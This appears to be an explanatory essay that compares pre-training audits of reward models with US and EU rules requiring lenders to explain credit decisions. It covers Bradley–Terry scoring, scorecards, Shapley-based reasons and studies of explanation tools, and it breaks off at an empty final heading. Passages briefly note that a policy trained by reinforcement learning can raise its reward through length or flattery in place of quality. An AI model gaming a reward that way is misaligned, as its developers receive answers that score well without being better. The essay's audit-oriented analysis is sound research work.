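# Auditing reward models before reinforcement learning: lessons from the regulation of credit scoring

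## What reward models and credit scores do

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which developers use to train a language model. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call the language model in this role the policy. Because the policy ends up producing more of whatever earns a high score, a mistake in the reward model can become a recurring mistake in the policy's answers. A pre-training audit therefore examines the finished reward model before any policy trains against it.

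Like a reward model, a credit score reduces a complicated case to one number with consequences. For decades, US law has required lenders to account for the scores they use. How much of their experience applies to reward models depends on how similar the two kinds of model are, and mathematically they are more similar than one might expect.

### Learning from pairs of answers

People are poor at grading answers on an absolute scale. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1, but can often say with confidence which of two answers is better. So developers collect comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a record of which one the rater chose. The rater may be a paid annotator, a subject expert or another AI system. Developers then add a small layer to a language model that turns its internal state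 at the end of an answer into a single number, and train the whole model so that the chosen answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones.

The Bradley–Terry formula, from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, connects numbers to choices. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

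The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equal rewards give a probability of one half. Suppose A has a reward of 3.1 and B a reward of 1.9. The difference is 1.2, so the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 0.77. The model predicts that raters would pick A about 77 times in 100.

Training compares that prediction with the rater's choice. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. Here the penalty is 0.26 if the rater chose A and 1.46 if the rater chose B. If the rater chose B, training lowers r(A) relative to r(B). Developers usually train on the data only once because further passes tend to overfit, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

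The calculation uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 100 to both, which changes 3.1 and 1.9 to 103.1 and 101.9, leaves the probability at 0.77. The amount added can also vary from prompt to prompt, because training never compares answers to different prompts. Each prompt's zero point is therefore arbitrary, and an answer about taxes with a reward of 3.1 is not necessarily better than an answer about cooking with a reward of 2.0. An auditor can meaningfully ask why an answer scored 1.2 more than another answer to the same prompt, but not why it scored 3.1.

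When a reward model is trained only on which answer raters preferred, a gap of 1.2 between two rewards reflects how predictable that preference is. Two answers could therefore sit far apart in reward over a trivial flaw, provided nearly every rater notices it and marks it down. Raters sometimes also record how much better the winning answer was, but the most common practice is to discard that information. Meta used it for Llama 2 and dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

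### What reinforcement learning does with the score

In each round of training the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm nudges the policy towards the ones that did well. The quantity it tries to make as large as possible is usually

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The first term is the average reward over the answers that the policy writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. β sets the size of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the log of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the answers the policy writes. If the starting model gives two possible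 answers equal chances and the trained policy gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly.

In practice, developers subtract β times an answer's log-ratio from its reward, as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes. This penalty is meant to keep the policy close to a model that already writes plausible text. It is common, but the training runs in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did not use it.

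*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution to the objective. The best policy gives each answer its starting probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling cancels any constant added to all the rewards, so again only differences between rewards affect the policy.

The same formula shows how strongly training can favour the higher-scoring answer. In the earlier example, A scores 1.2 higher than B. With β at 1, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of giving A rather than B by 3.3. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by e^12, about 160,000. Yet the reward model's scores imply that raters would pick B 23 times in 100. Real training stops short of the exact solution, but the arithmetic shows why optimisation can magnify small errors in a reward.

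### Points, odds and a cut-off

A lender wants to know how likely an applicant is to default, meaning to fall seriously behind on repayment. The classic tool is a scorecard, a table that assigns points to each fact about the applicant. A clerk could add up the points by hand. For *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), Poretschkin and Tabea Naeven built two scorecards from a public file of 150,000 borrowers, counting any payment more than 90 days overdue as a default. Here are two imaginary applicants scored on three factors from the manually built card. They are identical in all other respects.

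| Factor | First applicant | Points | Second applicant | Points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments 30–59 days late | none | 8 | one | −14 | 22 |
| Payments 90 days or more late | none | 6 | one | −35 | 41 |
| Monthly income | 12,000 | 5 | 4,000 | −2 | 7 |
| Total | | 19 | | −51 | 70 |

The developer calculates the points from data on past borrowers. Each factor is sorted into bands, and each band is given a "weight of evidence", which is the logarithm of a ratio, the share of all good borrowers who fall in the band divided by the share of all defaulters who do. For one late payment of 30–59 days the weight is −0.88, because that band holds a much larger share of the defaulters than of the good borrowers. KL divergence appears here too. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that each band's weight of evidence contributes to the divergence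 between good and bad borrowers. The developer then uses logistic regression to set how much each factor counts when all of them are considered together, and rescales the result into whole points.

The rescaling ties points to odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. In an example from *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), new information about an applicant's card debt raises the chance of default from 10% to 20%, so the odds of default go from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. Lenders commonly fix the number of points that doubles the odds of repayment. That number is 20 on Poretschkin's scorecards, so the 70 points between the two applicants multiply the odds by 2^3.5, or about 11.

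To give the total a meaning of its own, the lender also fixes one point on the scale. The documentation of toad, a software package for building scorecards, works through a scale on which 600 points means odds of 50 to 1 and every 20 points doubles them:

score = 487.123 + 28.8539 × ln(odds of repayment).

So about one in 51 applicants who score exactly 600 can be expected to default, and about one in 101 of those who score 620. The lender picks a cut-off and declines applicants below it. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes the same rule in terms of default probability, and adds that real decisions are usually messier, often with a person using the model as a guide.

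### Where the likeness holds and where it stops

Credit scorecards and reward models are both logistic. In a scorecard, the points, suitably scaled, add up to the logarithm of the odds that the applicant repays. In a reward model, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. On a lender's scale where 20 points double the odds, a reward difference of 1.2 would equal about 35 points.

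To explain a rejection, Nair and colleagues compare the applicant with a reference point, such as an applicant the lender would accept, and divide the difference in log-odds into a contribution from each factor. The law has its own rules about which of these a lender must report. Explaining why a reward model scores two answers differently is formally the same task. Scorecards do have the advantage that a score of 600 is meaningful for a single applicant, while a reward of 3.1 means nothing on its own.

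Credit scores are easier to check against outcomes than reward models are. A lender that accepted a thousand people at 600 points can wait a year or two and count how many defaulted, although it learns nothing this way about the people it turned down. The quality of an answer is a matter of judgement, and usually no later event shows that the rater was wrong. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test set for reward models, partly addresses this problem by including pairs in which one answer has a subtle but checkable fault, such as a bug or a false statement. Auditors can use these pairs to find out whether a reward model misses errors, but the pairs are little help in checking how it judges tone or tact.

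Credit inputs are also named columns, whereas an answer is free text. Poretschkin thought it wrong to score people on their age or number of dependents, so deleted those two columns, but nobody can delete length or a flattering tone from an answer that way. Named columns also make possible the factor-by-factor breakdown in the table above, which *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes as a regulatory requirement for scorecards. Even in credit, the breakdown gets harder when factors interact, because someone has to decide how to divide their joint effect. For a neural network that scores prose, no one has agreed on a list of factors to begin with. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a survey of reward designs, lists the single opaque number among the main weaknesses of ordinary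 reward models.

Credit scores and rewards also have different uses. Lenders use a credit score to make a decision about a person, who can ask for reasons and dispute a mistake. Developers use rewards to train a model over thousands or millions of batches. The public encounters the effects only later, in how a chatbot behaves, so no one is in the position of a rejected applicant. The policy can also raise its score in ways few applicants could, because training keeps searching for answers that score higher.

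### Which training signals an audit would reach

The obvious reward model to audit is the scalar kind, which learns from pairs of answers and returns a single number. As of 2026, many developers instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a language model grade each answer against it. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses this method to train agents to write research reports. The grader marks each criterion from 0 to 4, and the rubric score is the average of the marks, weighted by importance and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Three criteria with weights 3, 2 and 1 and marks of 4, 2 and 0 would give (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 6, or 0.67. Half of the final reward comes from this score and the rest from format, citations and tool use.

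A rubric grader resembles a scorecard in that it adds up named factors with fixed weights, so a difference between two scores can be broken down by criterion. But a language model assigns the mark for each criterion by reading free text, and those marks are the hard part to explain. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics make the training signal depend strongly on the quality of the grader. The proposed audit before reinforcement learning covers rubric graders for that reason, though a rubric score is not a log-odds and the Bradley–Terry interpretation of score differences does not apply to it.

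A bigger problem is that an audit before training assumes the grader won't change afterward. That is true in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where training changes only the policy. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes dropping scalar reward models and having the policy grade answers itself, with reinforcement learning improving its grading and its writing together. An audit before training would have covered only the first version of that grader.

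The proposal barely applies to rewards from a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. There is no learned score to explain, and reviewing such a checker is close to ordinary software testing. Developers still choose whether to reward style or brevity on top of correctness, and by how much. Some systems, such as the grader in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), also combine checkable and fuzzy criteria in one rubric. An audit of such a system would have to cover at least the fuzzy criteria.

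The wish to look inside reward models is not new. Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, a newsletter post from the early days of ChatGPT, urged OpenAI and Anthropic to give researchers access to theirs. Credit regulation suggests what an auditor might ask for once inside, and four requirements are candidates:

- reasons for individual score differences, comparable to those in an adverse action notice, the statement that tells a rejected applicant the main grounds for the decision;
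- tests for proxy features, which in credit are inputs that stand in for a protected trait such as race, and in a reward model are surface traits, such as length, that earn reward in place of quality;
- documentation of the data, the raters and the choices behind the model;
- independent validation by people who did not build the model and who have the standing to get it changed.

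## How the law makes lenders give reasons for a credit score

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, religion, sex and age. Since Congress amended it in 1976, US lenders have had to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected, in an adverse action notice. Lenders must also give reasons when they close an account, worsen its terms or refuse to raise a credit limit, because these count as adverse actions too.

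These notices are the precedent for asking a developer to explain individual score differences in a reward model. The rules specify precisely what a lender may say but give it considerable latitude in how to work out the reasons.

### What a notice must contain

Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which puts the act into practice, a lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it rejects the applicant, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender can't just say that the applicant missed the qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards.

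The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official interpretation of that section, *Comment for 1002.9*. It requires the stated reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. If the lender based the decision on a scoring model, it may name only factors in the model and must include every factor that was a principal reason. In the CFPB's example, the lender must disclose the age of the applicant's car if that was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what the car has to do with repaying a loan.

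The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The law sets no fixed number of reasons, although the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. If both a model and a loan officer took part in the decision, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. An applicant who passes the scoring stage but is turned down by the officer should therefore get the officer's reasons. If the score falls in a grey band between passing and failing, and the officer then rejects the applicant, the lender should give reasons from both stages.

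A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, separately requires a lender that used a credit score in an adverse action to disclose the score and the "key factors" that lowered it. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) gives the statutory definition, which lists up to four factors in order of their effect on the score, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. The Act also binds employers, landlords and insurers who act on a credit report.

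Giving the key factors does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because a score may be only one part of a decision. Suppose large card balances lowered an applicant's credit score, but the lender denied the loan mainly because the applicant's income was too low. The key factors would include the balances but not the income.

### What Congress wanted the reasons to do

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) collects the court rulings and congressional reports on the purpose of the notices. One purpose is to deter discrimination, on the theory that lenders who know they must explain a decision are less likely to base it on race or sex. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that this deterrent works mainly against lenders who directly treat people differently, and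 less against the use of factors that seem neutral but hurt one group more.

Congress also wanted to educate applicants. According to a 1976 Senate report, they would benefit from learning, for example, that they had moved to the area too recently, had just changed jobs or already owed too much. Finally, an applicant who knows the reasons can spot a mistake, such as a debt that belongs to someone else, and have the lender correct it.

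The same short list can't always serve all of these purposes well. Deterrence depends on naming whatever drove the decision, including things the applicant can't change. An applicant who hopes to qualify next year would rather hear about the things that can change. To catch an error, the applicant needs to know which entries would have changed the result if they had been different. For a reward model, the developer would be the person to educate, who can still retrain the model before using it.

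### One applicant, two sets of reasons

The official interpretation of Regulation B describes two acceptable methods for picking the principal reasons from a scoring model, and allows any other method that produces results substantially similar to either's. Both methods compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for that factor, then choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average. The first method uses the averages of applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, while the second uses the averages of all applicants.

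Suppose an applicant has 110 points at a lender whose cut-off is 160. More points are better. Utilisation is the share of available credit in use, delinquency means late payments, and inquiries are recent applications for credit.

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above cut-off | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 45 | 25 | 32 | 12 |
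| Utilisation | 30 | 40 | 10 | 55 | 25 |
| Delinquency | 45 | 50 | 5 | 52 | 7 |
| Inquiries | 15 | 30 | 15 | 22 | 7 |

The first method gives credit history as the top reason, followed by inquiries, while the second gives utilisation, followed by history. People who barely pass at this lender also use a lot of their credit, so the applicant's heavy use hardly stands out among them, but it does stand out among applicants in general. Both lists are accurate and both methods are lawful. If the notice had room for only two reasons, it would mention utilisation only under the second method, even though utilisation is probably the easiest of the four to improve.

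*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) traces the two methods to 1985 and says it is unclear whether lenders use them. Nair and colleagues, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, describe a different common practice, in which lenders compare the rejected applicant with an imaginary one who has the best or nearly the best value on every factor. Nair and colleagues think using a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable.

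They also consider using the nearest point at which the model would have approved the applicant as the reference point. The reasons would then describe the smallest change that would have led to approval. But this point differs between applicants, which makes it awkward to explain to customers, and it relies on a boundary that the lender has only estimated from data. A variant uses the nearest approval that the applicant could reach by changing only factors within their control.

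Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference point tied to the standard for approval and preferably close to the cut-off. A notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused credit instead of approving it, and comparing the applicant with someone well inside the approved group is a poor way to find that out. The CFPB's first method fits this argument. Nair and colleagues' example does not, because it uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each input, although their procedure would work with any reference point.

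Even when rejected applicants are compared only with people who barely passed, the choice of those people can change the main reason given for a rejection. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Agus Sudjianto and Denis Burakov simulated credit files, trained a model on them and explained 400 rejections in each of five runs. They compared each rejected applicant with 50 people who had barely passed, chosen first at random and then for their similarity to the applicant. Switching from the random group to the similar one changed the top reason for 32% of the applicants. To see how much the model's errors mattered, they also kept the random group and replaced the model with the true risks built into the simulation. This changed the top reason for only about 7%.

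One applicant's top reason changed with the comparison group, although the applicant's file and the model stayed the same. This applicant, chosen because the change was so large, had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of a credit limit. The random group also used 53% of their limits on average, but only 54% of them had any account 30 or more days late, so the top reason was delinquency. Everyone in the similar group had late payments, but they used only 27% of their limits on average, so the top reason became card debt.

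An auditor who compares two answers to the same prompt faces the same choice. A long, flattering answer may appear to score higher because of its length if the other answer is curt, or because of its flattery if the other answer is also long.

### Dividing up a joint effect

In the invented example, the score is the sum of the points, so each shortfall is that factor's contribution to the gap. For models in which factors interact, Nair and colleagues propose a procedure that works in log-odds of default.

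The lender first groups related inputs into factors that would make sense as reasons. Starting from the reference applicant, it switches the factors one at a time to the rejected applicant's values and records how much each switch raises the log-odds. The amounts depend on the order of the switches, so the procedure averages over every possible order. Write f for the model's log-odds of default, D for the rejected applicant's values and A for the reference applicant's. With two factors, the contribution of the first is

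E₁ = ½ × {[f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + [f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)]}.

The first square bracket is the effect of switching factor 1 when factor 2 has already switched, and the second is its effect when factor 2 has not. The contributions always add up to the whole gap between the two applicants. Three factors can switch in six orders, which requires running eight combinations of values through the model. Each further factor doubles the number of combinations. The averaging rule comes from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. Researchers call the version with a fixed reference point Baseline Shapley. The lender lists the factors with the largest contributions in the notice. Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for the procedure.

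Shanklin and colleagues constructed an example in which the procedure fails to identify the most useful correction. A short credit history and high utilisation together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but either one alone has no effect. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. Whichever of history and utilisation switches first adds nothing, and the other then adds 4, so averaging over the two orders gives each 2. That is less than delinquency or inquiries, even though correcting either history or utilisation would lower the log-odds by 4.

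| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A notice limited to two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries but omit utilisation, even though correcting utilisation alone would divide the odds of default by about 55, compared with about 20 for delinquency. If a credit bureau had misreported the applicant's utilisation, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. A notice with four reasons would include utilisation, but only because this example has just four factors.

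Ranking the factors by the last column instead could leave a penalty out of the notice, as an example from Shanklin and colleagues shows. Suppose a penalty of 4 applies if either of two factors is bad, and the applicant is bad on both. Correcting one factor leaves the penalty in place, so the last column would show zero for each. The Shapley procedure again gives each factor 2. A contribution of 2 can therefore mean that correcting that factor alone would remove the whole penalty, or that it would change nothing.

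Shanklin and colleagues argue that the demand for faithfulness, meaning that an explanation should accurately describe what the model did with a particular input, leaves open what the explanation claims. Researchers have several tests of faithfulness, which can give conflicting results. Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a replacement rule.

In their first example, the four factors raise the applicant's log-odds by 9.5 in total, and two common tests rank the notices differently. One test removes the named factors, here by resetting them to the reference applicant's values, and ranks a notice higher the further the score falls. Resetting delinquency and inquiries lowers the score by 5.5, while resetting delinquency and utilisation lowers it by 7, so the notice that mentions utilisation ranks higher. The other test keeps only the named factors, resets everything else, and ranks a notice higher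 the more of the score remains. Delinquency and inquiries alone preserve 5.5, while delinquency and utilisation preserve only 3, so the notice that mentions inquiries ranks higher.

An audit rule that only required faithful explanations of a reward model would have the same gap. The rule would need to specify a test of faithfulness, and the choice of test depends on whether the developer wants to know which features are enough to produce a high score or how much the score would drop without them.

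### What a reason assumes about the applicant

Barocas and his co-authors compare principal reasons with counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed the result. For example, "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" is a principal reason, while a counterfactual explanation might be that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. The counterfactual is more useful to someone planning to reapply, but it can mislead. If a decision depended largely on something the applicant can't change, a method that searches for the easiest change will produce an explanation based on something else. That would defeat the purpose of a law meant to expose discrimination, which is an argument for principal reasons even though they are vaguer.

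Both kinds of explanation rest on assumptions that Barocas and colleagues consider easy to overlook. One is that a change in a factor corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant told to raise their income might find a better-paid job, but this would reset their length of employment and might lead to another rejection. Waiting for a pay rise at the same firm would improve both factors, so a smaller increase in income might be enough for approval.

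Another assumption is that a method can compare factors measured in different units. One lender's data might make a year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income, and another's might make it equivalent to $10,000, so the two lenders could give the same person different reasons. This is less of a problem for the CFPB's two methods, which compare points instead of dollars and years. But the same number of points can take very different amounts of effort to gain. Gaining ten points for credit history may take years, while gaining ten for utilisation might take one large card payment.

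Explanations also do not account for the rest of the applicant's life. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance is unlikely to stay in the old one to improve a credit score. Explanations also depend on the model behaving simply. Lenders retrain their models, so advice can go out of date before the applicant has acted on it. A model might also favour people who have been in a job for two to four years over those who have stayed for five or more. An applicant given "length of employment" as a reason could not then tell whether they had been in their job for too short or too long a time, and the official interpretation does not require the lender to say.

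Barocas and colleagues also object to the power that lenders gain by choosing the reasons. The reasons cover only a few of many factors, and the law mostly lets the lender choose which. For instance, an explanation of how to get a loan has to assume an interest rate, and a lender could choose the rate that suits its profits. The applicant sees only the chosen reasons and can't tell whether another method would have produced different ones. Showing more explanations would help, but enough of them would reveal the model, which lenders want to keep secret.

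### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB said that lenders still had to give specific reasons when their models were too complex to explain. A lender's failure to understand its own model was no defence, and lenders could not use a complex model if that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB noted in a footnote that tools that explain a model after the fact only approximate it, so lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. Experiments are needed to find out whether the available tools would pass such a check.

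The second circular, from September 2023, said that lenders using the checklist of common reasons on the CFPB's sample forms may not tick the nearest reason if it isn't the real one. In the CFPB's example, a model rejects someone because of their profession. Ticking "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because of future earnings. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history", for example by naming the type of shop. A similar case arose in 2008, when the Federal Trade Commission accused the card company CompuCredit of limiting credit lines partly because customers used businesses such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

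On 12 May 2025 the CFPB announced that it was withdrawing 67 guidance documents, including both circulars. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the CFPB was still reviewing its guidance and said the withdrawal was not necessarily final.

The circulars were statements of policy that imposed no legal requirements of their own, so the duty to give reasons did not depend on them. As Shanklin and colleagues note, the act and the official interpretation remain in force, and a 2026 rule that changed other parts of Regulation B did not change the notice requirements. The official interpretation requires accurate reasons and makes no exception for complicated models, so most of what the CFPB said in 2022 still follows from existing text. But the explicit instruction to validate explanation tools is gone,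 and the official interpretation has no equivalent. A regulator could still argue that an unchecked approximation is not an accurate reason, but would have to make that argument from scratch.

### The European Union's version

The European Union reaches a similar result through data protection law. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The leading case on credit scores is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator in Austria had refused a woman a phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and argued that trade secrecy excused it from saying more.

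An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The firm supplied nothing further, yet the Vienna authority enforcing the ruling decided that the firm had complied, and the woman went back to court. An expert appointed by the second court said she should receive the data used about her, the formula, the value she got for each factor and the bands within which different data earn the same value. For a points-based scorecard, this would disclose nearly all of the card. The expert said she should also receive a list of other scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the information.

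The Court of Justice of the European Union gave its ruling on 27 February 2025. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It could be appropriate to say how much different data would have changed the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over an algorithm is not enough. A detailed account of every step is not enough either, according to a summary by the German data protection site datenschutz-notizen.

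EU law therefore requires the "how" that US lenders may leave out, and it leans towards counterfactual explanations. But it is no more specific than US law about the method. The Court's suggestion about different data does not specify which data to vary or by how much, so the problem of the reference point arises here too.

The two systems differ most over secrecy. A US notice reveals little about the model because it names only a few factors, but the applicant cannot check it. The Court of Justice ruled that a firm claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access to trade secrets. The GDPR binds the staff of data protection authorities to professional secrecy, so they can see information that a firm would not show its customers.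 For developers who treat their reward models as trade secrets, the European procedure is a more useful precedent than the US notice because it allows an outsider to compare an explanation with the model behind it.

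## Whether credit explanations have worked

For most of the time that US lenders have had to explain rejections, they took the reasons from scorecards and other simple models. The duty to explain still works for a model with hundreds of inputs only if software can find what drove a rejection and rejected applicants get some use from the reasons. There is good evidence about whether software can do this, but very little about whether applicants benefit.

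*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study Blattner and Spiess (2023) ran at Stanford with the nonprofit research organisation FinRegLab, is the main public test of the software. They selected more than 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012 from credit bureau records on a representative sample of 50 million Americans. They then built four models to predict who would default within two years. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 features each. A larger neural network and XGBoost, a method that adds up the results of many small decision trees, used all 652. With the extra features, XGBoost ranked a borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who did not 87% of the time, compared with 82% for the logistic regression.

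The researchers counted anyone with a predicted default risk above 10% as rejected and drew 3,000 people at random from those XGBoost rejected. Five technology companies ran their own explanation tools on these cases, and the researchers added four open-source versions. Each tool had to name the four features that contributed most to each rejection.

### Whether the tools found the real reasons

All nine tools belonged to one of two families, SHAP or LIME. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction, using the same averaging rule that Nair and colleagues proposed for adverse action notices. With 652 features, there are far too many combinations to try, so the software approximates the average. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) generates fictional applicants similar to the real one, records the model's predictions for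 them and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's weights indicate which features matter for applicants of that kind.

Four of the tools listed the features with the largest positive SHAP values, meaning those that raised the predicted risk most. Two others ranked features by the size of their SHAP values and ignored the sign, so a feature that strongly favoured the applicant could appear among the reasons for rejection. The remaining three used LIME.

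Blattner and Spiess tested fidelity, their word for faithfulness, in two ways. First, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named features and checked whether the model accepted that person. If it did, something other than the four features must have mattered. Second, they improved the four features where possible and counted how often the predicted risk dropped below 10%. The table compares the results with those for four features picked at random.

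| Test | Positive SHAP | LIME | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: similar applicants accepted (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Complex models: approved after the four changes (higher is better) | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Logistic model: similar applicants accepted | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Logistic model: approved after the four changes | 9% | 16% | 2% |

On the complex models, the tools that used positive SHAP values did well and LIME was barely better than guessing. Changing the features that LIME identified raised the predicted risk slightly on average. Ignoring the sign of the SHAP values also gave worse results, and with the worse of the two tools that did so, the model had accepted 24% of the similar applicants. LIME did much better on the logistic model and beat SHAP on the second test, perhaps because a linear formula suits a model that is close to linear. A tool that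 passes on a simple model may therefore fail on a complex one, so an auditor would need to test it on the model under review.

Because nobody knew the true reasons for these rejections, the tests can show that a tool beats random guessing or another tool, but not that it found the four most important features.

### Whether the tools agreed

Two lenders using the same model on the same applicant could send different notices because they had bought different explanation software. Blattner and Spiess counted how many of the four features each pair of tools had in common. They then repeated the count after sorting the features into 14 groups, such as loan balance, credit utilisation and severe delinquency.

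| Tools compared | Logistic model | Logistic, grouped | Complex models | Complex, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All SHAP tools | 2.40 | 2.75 | 1.29 | 1.80 |
| Positive SHAP only | 2.38 | 2.71 | 1.79 | 2.25 |
| LIME tools | 1.14 | 2.64 | 0.31 | 1.51 |

Grouping the features raised agreement in every case, but most among the LIME tools, which had scored badly on fidelity. With only 14 groups, two poor tools will often pick the same one by chance. The SHAP tools named related features even when they did not name identical ones, which is better evidence that they were finding something real. On a scale where 100 means perfectly correlated, features that two positive-SHAP tools listed in the same position averaged 45 on the complex models, compared with 17 for pairs of features picked at random and 13 for the LIME tools.

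In *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a policy paper published alongside the study, FinRegLab concludes that grouping features is particularly important for machine learning models because any handful of their inputs explains little. Lenders already group features when they translate a model's output into the standard phrases on a notice. But grouping hides detail. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out that a large contribution from a group of card-debt features does not reveal whether the problem was high utilisation, a high balance or a low credit limit. These call for different responses from the applicant.

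The reasons given for a rejection also depended on which model the lender had chosen. The two complex models were about equally accurate, but when the same positive-SHAP tool explained the same rejection under each, only 30% of the features it named matched. Blattner and Spiess do not count this as a failure, because two models can learn different patterns from the same data and an explanation should describe the model in use.

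No one seems to have directly replicated their study. The closest work is *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (Lin and Wang, 2025), a smaller experiment that trained XGBoost 100 times on the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, changing only the random seed. The 100 models were almost equally accurate. SHAP ranked some variables consistently across the models and others inconsistently, depending on the variable's importance. Lin and Wang ranked variables by importance across all customers, so their results do not show how often one person's reasons would change after retraining.

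### Whether the reasons led to approval

For their usability test, Blattner and Spiess asked companies to do more than current law requires and propose changes that would get each of the 3,000 applicants approved within a year. The companies knew which features could change in that time and how much they typically changed. Some used trial and error on the features with the highest SHAP values, while others used search algorithms. The researchers then made the proposed changes in the data and ran the model again.

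| Model | Average changes per applicant | Applicants approved | Changes larger than any seen in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

The averages hide a trade-off between keeping advice short and winning approval. On the XGBoost model, one tool proposed 235 changes per applicant and won approval for 98% of applicants. That implies the other three proposed about four changes each and won approval for only about 15%, so advice short enough to fit in a letter mostly failed. Even the logistic model's 80% approval rate overstates how well the tools worked. One tool got every applicant approved with four changes each, but about half of those changes were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data.

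The features an applicant would need to change to get approved were also mostly different from the reasons given for the rejection. On the complex models, a company's two lists for the same applicant typically shared one feature, and for more than a third of applicants they shared none. The companies agreed even less with each other about what an applicant should change. On XGBoost, two companies' proposals had nothing in common for 88% of applicants.

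### Why complex models are harder to explain

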